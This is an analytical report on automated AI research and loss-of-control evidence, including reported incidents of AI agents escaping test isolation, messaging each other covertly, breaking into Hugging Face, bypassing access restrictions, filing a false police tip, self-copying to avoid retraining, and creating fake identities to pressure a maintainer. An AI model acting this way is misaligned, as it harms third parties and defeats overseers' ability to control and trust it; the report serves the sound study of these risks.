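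*Beyond Final Scores* also found a gap between the agents' best results and their average ones. A company can run the same task many times and keep the best result if a computer can tell which one is best. The average is a better guide to performance on work that people have to judge one piece at a time.

Any such verdict may soon be out of date. In late 2023, the best models in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations completed fewer than 5 per cent of the software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40 per cent. Air and colleagues cite an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that pace held from mid-2025 to December 2026, the tasks became about 20 times as long. Completing longer tasks still doesn't show whether an agent can choose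 a good problem, but it leaves people with fewer decisions to make along the way.

### Whether AI systems can do the safety research

Safeguards can keep pace with automated research only if AI speeds up safety work too. There is little evidence that it can. Chan and colleagues mention one safety research problem on which AI systems beat human experts, but safety work also includes very different tasks.

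In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents found ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Judging an idea before anyone has tried it is a different skill. A company could test it by showing a model 100 pairs of research proposals and counting how often it prefers the same proposal as a panel of experts. A model that guessed would match the panel on at least 60 pairs about 3 per cent of the time. If the company tested ten such models, there would be a 25 per cent chance that at least one of them reached 60. A score slightly above chance is therefore weak evidence of judgement, especially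 when it is the best score from several models.

AI systems that do safety research must also report their findings honestly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, summarises an experiment in which models labelled their own answers as safe or unsafe, in a monitored stage and an unmonitored one. The models had a reason to cheat, because their results in the monitored stage would affect how soon their abilities could develop further. The researchers found no overt sign that models mislabelled answers to avoid oversight. In a related experiment, they compared how models responded to harmful requests in the two stages, and some advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception.

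Labelling an answer is much simpler than checking a new model for hidden faults, so the reassuring result covers only a small part of the work a company might want to hand over.

### What models do when nobody asks

The replication tests provide little evidence about unprompted behaviour, because the researchers told the agents to replicate. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, although success rates on its replication tests had risen twelvefold. It also had not seen models spontaneously underperform to hide their abilities, though some could do so when told to.

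Models sometimes try to copy themselves in experiments designed to provoke it. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), whose results Air and colleagues summarise, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Pan and colleagues saw cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself before they could.

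These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied the threat and made the opportunity easy to find. A model might also be acting out the role the situation suggests.

The absence of spontaneous attempts is also hard to interpret, because no number of uneventful trials can prove that a model will never make one. If a model behaves well in 1,000 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In a company with 2 million AI researchers, the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate, about 6,000 would misbehave at that rate if each faced one situation like those in the trials. The 0.3 per cent limit holds only if the trials resemble the real work and the model cannot tell the two apart.

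Systems can also drift into unsafe behaviour without any hidden plan. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test of this with 11 models and 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The agents kept records of earlier jobs that had earned good feedback and used them to decide what to do next. In customer service, ten of the 11 models acted unsafely in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 10 per cent or less without the records. For example, an agent might offer an unauthorised refund because earlier generosity had earned good feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with no unsafe responses in any of the four fields.

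A reminder to act safely cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in sales from 100 per cent to zero, but left its rate in customer service at 100 per cent. The experiment did not change the models' weights, so it is only a rough analogue of AI systems training their successors. It is still relevant to automated research, where agents would also learn from records of what worked, and a shortcut that raised a score once could become a habit before anyone noticed.

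Tests of ability are a poor guide to unintended loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models in simulated scenarios and found that ability alone could not explain the differences in risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, partly because it was better at evading the monitor.

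### How far to trust the experiments

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as replication, strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the authors independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory, then settled disagreements by majority vote.

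They rate loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that some evidence supports the risk but has serious weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability. They gave six of the eight properties the same grade. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

Uuk and colleagues gave replication the lower grade of "speculative" because their review included only two studies of it, and they disagreed. They counted Pan and colleagues' results as evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as evidence that they can't. But RepliBench found only that models from early 2025 lacked some of the necessary skills, which gives little reason to think that models from late 2026 still lack them. A positive result should still hold, since newer models can presumably do anything the older ones could.

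The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the 2026 tests. Under its rules, a property counts as weakly plausible when most of the usable evidence supports it. Air and colleagues' experiments would be a second study in favour of replication and might well raise its grade, although their use of prepared servers would count against them.

Uuk and colleagues found the most evidence on strategic deception, with seven assessments, four of them weakly in favour. But most of the studies had prompted or strongly guided the model towards deception. This is a serious weakness in evidence about automated research, where the question is whether a model would start to deceive people on its own.

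The same weakness matters much less for deliberate release, since a person could give the model exactly that guidance. Uuk and colleagues excluded loss of control that somebody intends, so their verdict does not apply to deliberate release. Readers assessing deliberate release could set aside most of the review's doubts about whether models have dangerous tendencies of their own. Its doubts about realism still apply, because an agent that succeeds against an undefended server may fail against a defended one, whatever its owner has told it to do.

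If anything, the choice of studies probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential papers, and papers that find nothing alarming rarely become influential.

More realistic experiments would help, but Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can make tests of the most dangerous abilities fully realistic. Somebody would have to deliberately release an agent onto the open internet to find out whether it can obtain its own servers and outlast the people trying to remove it.

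## Agents that people set loose and agents that got out

Real cases have some of the realism that laboratory tests lack. In some, a person deliberately started an AI agent and left it to act with little supervision. In others, a company was testing or using its own AI agents when they went beyond the limits its staff thought they had set.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, an anonymous user told an AI agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, among other goals. The user named the agent ChaosGPT and ran it on Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out with tools such as web search. Auto-GPT normally required approval before each step, but the user turned that requirement off.

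The agent looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit a second AI agent, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter until Twitter suspended the account. It harmed no one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's 2023 overview attributes this to the agent's inability to make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

People could also have stopped ChaosGPT at any time. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could have cut off access, and the user could have closed the program. The user posted recordings of the run, which suggests a stunt. ChaosGPT shows that somebody will give an agent such an order, but it is weak evidence about how many people would release a dangerous agent, because someone willing to start an agent that obviously can't destroy humanity may well hesitate to start one that might.

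### Conway and Moltbook

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen launched Conway, a service that rents servers and computing power directly to AI agents. The person who starts an agent writes its first instructions and puts some money in its cryptocurrency wallet. The agent pays its own running costs from the wallet and has to earn more before the money runs out.

Some agents have earned cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs, but it is unclear how much demand there is for their work. Bronsdon, who paid an agent $8 to write about its "life", presumably wanted the piece because an agent had written it. Such customers would soon lose interest if thousands of agents offered the same thing. An agent that can't pay for its servers stops running, and most presumably end that way. Even an agent that earns enough depends on Conway for its servers, so the company can shut it down.

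In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. People told their agents to join, and the agents then came back regularly to read and write without further instructions. They discussed consciousness, invented a religion and complained about their owners.

The agents on the site were less independent than they looked. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. The site also had no way to check that an agent had written a post, so people may have written some of the most alarming posts themselves or told their agents what to write. Meta bought the site in March.

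The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research worry that agents could become an "invasive species" online. The comparison suits self-funding agents quite well, because an invasive species can spread without hostile intent if it finds food and multiplies faster than people remove it. A careless owner can introduce one as easily as a malicious one. But most introduced species die out, and agents, unlike most species, depend on a company that can cut off the resources they need.

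ChaosGPT, Conway and Moltbook are weak forms of deliberate release. ChaosGPT was given hostile instructions but had almost no ability to carry them out. The agents on Conway and Moltbook were more capable, but their owners mostly wanted income or entertainment. In all three cases, someone could still turn the agents off.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. The agents could still install software through an internal service, and flaws in that service gave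 them a way out.

The problems had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and technical report give the following sequence of events.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that needs a missing file leaves a note for other agents on the software service. Others find it and start leaving notes too. |
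| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. Staff take it offline, close the known gaps and resume testing. |
| 8–9 July | Agents find new ways to leave notes and reach the internet. |
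| 10–13 July | Agents find login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and use them together with unknown software flaws to enter the company's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has broken in. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and makes its own role public. |

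Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. It did not yet know who was responsible. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already contained the attack when OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face's staff had first tried a model from a leading American company, but the model's safeguards against hacking got in their way, so they switched to the Chinese open-weight model.

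Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken over four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. That is an average of nearly three actions a minute.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but the company reports no effect on customer data or its products. The harm was small compared with what such access would have allowed.

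### Warnings that nobody put together

Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the break-in. One team saw agents leaving notes and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks earlier. The staff who followed up the alert on 27 June also found that agents were using the software service as a message board, but OpenAI reports that they did not think they needed to stop the test. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not realise how important the messages were. They closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed two days after the service went offline.

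OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. Monitoring them might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved the monitors after studying what the agents had done. Even so, staff could have acted on the June alert without any new technology.

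### Why the agents kept going

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. As they spent more effort on a task, some tried increasingly risky methods and eventually attacked other companies to look for the answers.

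Most of these agents had already found the correct flag by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, a professor of engineering at Oxford, says the model "wasn't malicious" and was only doing what its training had optimised it to do. OpenAI's findings partly support him, since one of the training runs behind the research model reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. But a badly specified goal does not fully explain the break-in, because some agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised,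 and carried on.

In one case, an agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's models therefore had some restraint, but it was unreliable, and one agent could persuade another to abandon it.

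### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It is isolating its test environments more strictly and now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing with tools. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

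After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the pace of the July break-in, agents could take about 80 more actions in that time. OpenAI aims to eventually have the most severe alerts trigger an automatic shutdown.

The company also tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. With the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for ordinary customers, but it doesn't address deliberate release, because someone who runs an open-weight model can leave such safeguards out.

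### Anthropic's October disclosure

The Hugging Face agents were at least supposed to be hacking something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, from evaluations and the company's own use of Claude. The company sorts them into four groups:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
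- It got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, points out that the cases Anthropic describes in detail arose during tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms.

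The best-known case happened on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on a tip form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

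The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records. The website had marked it as spam, so no detective had seen it. A convincing false tip could have wasted investigators' time or raised a family's hopes, and the police pointed out that such cases involve grieving families.

Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it gets around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI used the same word for what its agents did when they couldn't solve a task. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company or to hacking tests.

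Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures work, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases, but it does not rely on them, because users give Claude vague tasks every day. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

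Better monitoring for escapes might not have stopped the false tip. In August, Anthropic had described a new tool that blocks a model's action if the model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). But Haiku's task took place on real web pages, so it didn't need to break out of anything. A monitor would have had to recognise that Haiku should not submit this particular form.

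### More serious cases at Anthropic and in Britain

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four incidents it had disclosed earlier, in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 computers belonging to people not involved in the test.

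The false instructions partly excuse Claude's behavior. In its reasoning in that case, Claude noted that the action would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the environment was staged. Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It reports that Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

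The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own hacking tests, where it deliberately allowed internet access. A Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the person who maintained it. A human maintainer saw through the attempt and rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of harm, but called the incident the first clear real-world case of risks from autonomy and deception without specific prompting.

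Uuk and colleagues criticised laboratory studies of deception mainly because the researchers had usually steered the model towards it. The British test is useful evidence because the model came up with the fake identities itself after the researchers asked it to hack a simulated network.

### Safeguards failed, but research did not accelerate itself

None of the incidents at OpenAI, at Anthropic or in Britain was a deliberate release. People removed some safeguards on purpose, as someone releasing an agent would, but they wanted the agents to stay within the test. IST finds that the July and August cases shared three conditions: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Someone deliberately releasing an agent could easily arrange all three.

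They weren't cases of self-accelerating research either. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to design better AI systems, and the incident slowed the company's research.

However, it showed how safeguards can fall behind in a company developing AI quickly. More than two months passed between the first note on the message board and the alert on 19 July. At the old pace of research, that delay might fall within a single generation of models. If each generation lasted 18 days, as in the earlier example of research at ten times the speed, the company would be on its fourth generation by the time the alert came.

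Rebuilding the software service wiped the message board but did not correct the agents' tendency to write messages. The agents that found a new way to leave notes on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind that model. If such a model had been designing its own successor, it might have passed the tendency on.

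### Indicators and warning levels

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list worrying behaviours, called indicators, and then collect documented cases of them, called indications. The next table lists the seven indicators and the cases IST applied them to in August 2026.

| Indicator | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, data or other resources without permission | OpenAI, Anthropic and the British test |
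| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that worked in training | OpenAI |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | The British test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or situations, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control | The British test |
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Mentioned for the cases as a group |
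| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | None |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over time | None |

IST could also have classified the OpenAI case as manipulation, because the message board fits well within IST's definition of the term, which includes coordination between AI systems that circumvents human control.

The indicators feed into a scale of warning levels:

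| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
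| 5 | Fundamental failure of control, with harm on a large scale and few ways to contain it |

On 6 August, IST put the incidents at Level 2. Although they began as tests, IST counted them as more than research findings because the agents had reached real systems. If the October cases count for the same reason, Level 3 now seems a better fit. They add incidents with the same pattern of persistence, in uses as different as web searches and scientific analysis. The British case had three indicators at once, which is one of the signs of Level 4, but the incidents are not widespread and have done little measurable harm.

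IST's scale works less well for deliberate release. Several of its indicators depend on an agent doing something that nobody authorised or intended, but ChaosGPT did what its user told it to do, so its behaviour would probably count as normal operation. A far more capable agent that a person had told to rent servers and install copies of itself might also look normal at first, and attract attention only when it stole something or resisted shutdown. To get an earlier warning, analysts would have to watch what people tell their agents to do as well as how the agents behave.

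### How common such cases are

We can't tell from the known incidents how often agents exceed their limits. In the British tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. By contrast, Anthropic's first review of its own hacking tests found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

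The two figures differ so much because the British agents had internet access and no safeguards against hacking, while Anthropic's total covers every run in which the company thought Claude could have obtained internet access. In many of those runs, Claude may never have obtained it. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, in which customers rarely ask for a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on.

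We can't calculate a rate for deliberate release because nobody counts the people who start agents and leave them unsupervised. Failed attempts rarely become public unless the owner wants an audience, as ChaosGPT's owner did.

Some incidents probably remain undiscovered. Anthropic's first review missed one of the four serious cases, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An automated first stage screened about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own records, although the search relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others.

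Other companies may have searched less thoroughly or published less, and Torr suspects that some have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face. Victims can't be relied on to reveal incidents that companies miss or don't publish, either. Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and IST warns that similar break-ins at less well-defended organisations could easily have done more damage. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost three months without knowing what it was. If someone releases an agent from their own computer, no company has a transcript to search.

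Past cases also may not predict how stronger systems will behave. As IST notes, OpenAI disclosed in July that earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle in the test environment. A company that judged the research model by its predecessors would have expected it to give up too. Better training could make future models more restrained, but greater ability will give them more ways around a restriction.

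Future incidents may also be harder to find. OpenAI's agents left notes that investigators could read afterwards, and Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four serious cases. But investigators can only study the incidents they discover, so they would miss any in which a model successfully hid the evidence.

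## What AI companies' own research data show

The Hugging Face incident slowed OpenAI's research, so it helps little in judging how far AI research has begun to speed itself up. Almost all the evidence on that comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the public record as patchy and voluntary. CSET considers that record insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

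Companies can most easily measure the early stages of research, such as how much code people and AI agents write. But self-accelerating research depends on the last stage, how fast the models improve. A large increase in code can lead to a smaller increase in that speed, because some code is useless, many experiments fail, and there may not be enough chips to test good ideas right away.

### Code and agent workdays

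In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code added to the company's software in September. It also said that the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an earlier figure for Claude's share.

A 90 per cent share doesn't mean engineers get ten times as much done. If Claude writes nine lines for every line a person writes, those nine may replace work people used to do, or they may be charts and test scripts that nobody would have bothered with before. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers in this position would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

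A study of software developers supports this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before. Downloads did not rise to match the extra coding either. The gap may be smaller in AI research, since code for an experiment is useful as soon as it runs, even if nobody else downloads it. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that a 45-fold rise in code means anything close to a 45-fold rise in research.

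In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern can do a lot of the work, but someone else usually chooses the problem and checks the result. OpenAI has also reported a rise in agent workdays per researcher, a measure of how much work AI agents do for each person on the research staff. The rise shows that researchers are handing over more work, but not how useful the results are, because a day spent on a failed experiment counts as much as a day spent finding a better training method.

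### How much of the research Claude leads

A more direct measure is the share of research that AI systems lead themselves. Anthropic proposes this measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's own models rate who led each part of its AI research and development. By their ratings, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

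Claude models are grading Claude's contribution, so the ratings may be biased. A modest bias could turn a true figure of 20 per cent into a reported 26, but it could hardly explain the whole rise since February. The result also depends on how the company divides up the work, since leading a hundred small bug fixes is not the same as leading one large training run.

On its own, a 26 per cent share would not speed up research much. If Claude's share took no time at all and people did the other 74 per cent at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up today must therefore come mostly from Claude helping with research that people still lead.

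Leading research also takes judgement about what to try next. The Next Web describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Many research tests don't measure this ability. However, choosing the next step is easier than choosing the whole project.

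AI systems have improved much faster at research tasks with a known answer. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that success rates on it rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later.

### METR's estimate

The best evidence on how fast the models themselves are improving comes from an outside study of Anthropic's data, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the company's internal records on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

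METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Anthropic models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

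After considering the other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade, so the estimate may not apply to more open-ended work.

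METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

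AI systems were not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that they soon might. So AI systems have started to help build their successors, but people are still involved in the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

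### How solid the doubling is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic also went through a fairly slow period before late 2025, so a return to normal could look like an acceleration.

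Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Progress can speed up without automated research. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People can invent a method like that without much help from AI, and it may speed up progress for a while without making the next one easier to find. METR's attribution of the doubling to AI is therefore as important as the doubling itself, and much harder to check.

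Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and withholding the information would improve safety if it slowed a race. But readers have to take METR's word for the most important part of the argument, and METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

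METR's judgement deserves some trust. Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work but did not pay it, and METR kept control of its conclusions. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected much acceleration, so it was unlikely to have been looking for evidence of it. One reason for caution is that, as METR notes, it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

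Companies don't always withhold so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Details of how to speed up research are presumably worth more to a competitor than a description of the risks, so future measurements of acceleration may well have the same gaps.

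### What a doubled pace implies

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI models improve through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate. Software then has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because half of three plus half of one is two.

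Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to the research itself. Making discoveries three times as fast with the same chips would then take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about these inputs, she estimates that labour must speed up 4 to 9 times. She then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

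The next table applies the same simple model to METR's range and to the tenfold case of Hendrycks and colleagues. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find. The last two columns use the earlier example of a company that needs two months to check each six-month generation of models.

| Overall pace | Required pace of software progress | Required speed-up of labour | Length of a six-month generation | Time left after a two-month check |
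|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 2 months | None |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times | 18 days | None; three more generations have begun |

At twice the old pace, a decade of progress takes five years, and at ten times the old pace it takes one. Reaching the tenfold pace in this model would take about 40 times the labour speed-up that a doubling does, so it is still a long way off by that measure. However, the time between the two could be short. In Chan and colleagues' growth model, which assumes full automation, software progress goes from twice to ten times its starting pace in about seven and a half months. Anthropic's research is not fully automated, so that calculation does not apply to it yet.

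As the column on safety checks shows, a two-month check still fits at the doubled pace but leaves one month to correct any problems instead of four. At three times the old pace, which METR would not find surprising, it leaves no time for corrections. A company would therefore run short of time for testing long before research became ten times as fast.

Cotra's tenfold figure for labour is close to Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speedup. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. Respondents voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People may also count tasks they would never have done without AI, which makes them feel faster but adds little of value.

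It is also unclear how to convert such answers into research progress. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic had not explained its conversion, and considered the possibility that the company expected progress to double only once its survey reached 40. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled when the polls stood at 12. If both numbers are about right, a warning set to trigger at 40 would have come far too late.

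### Whether safeguards kept pace

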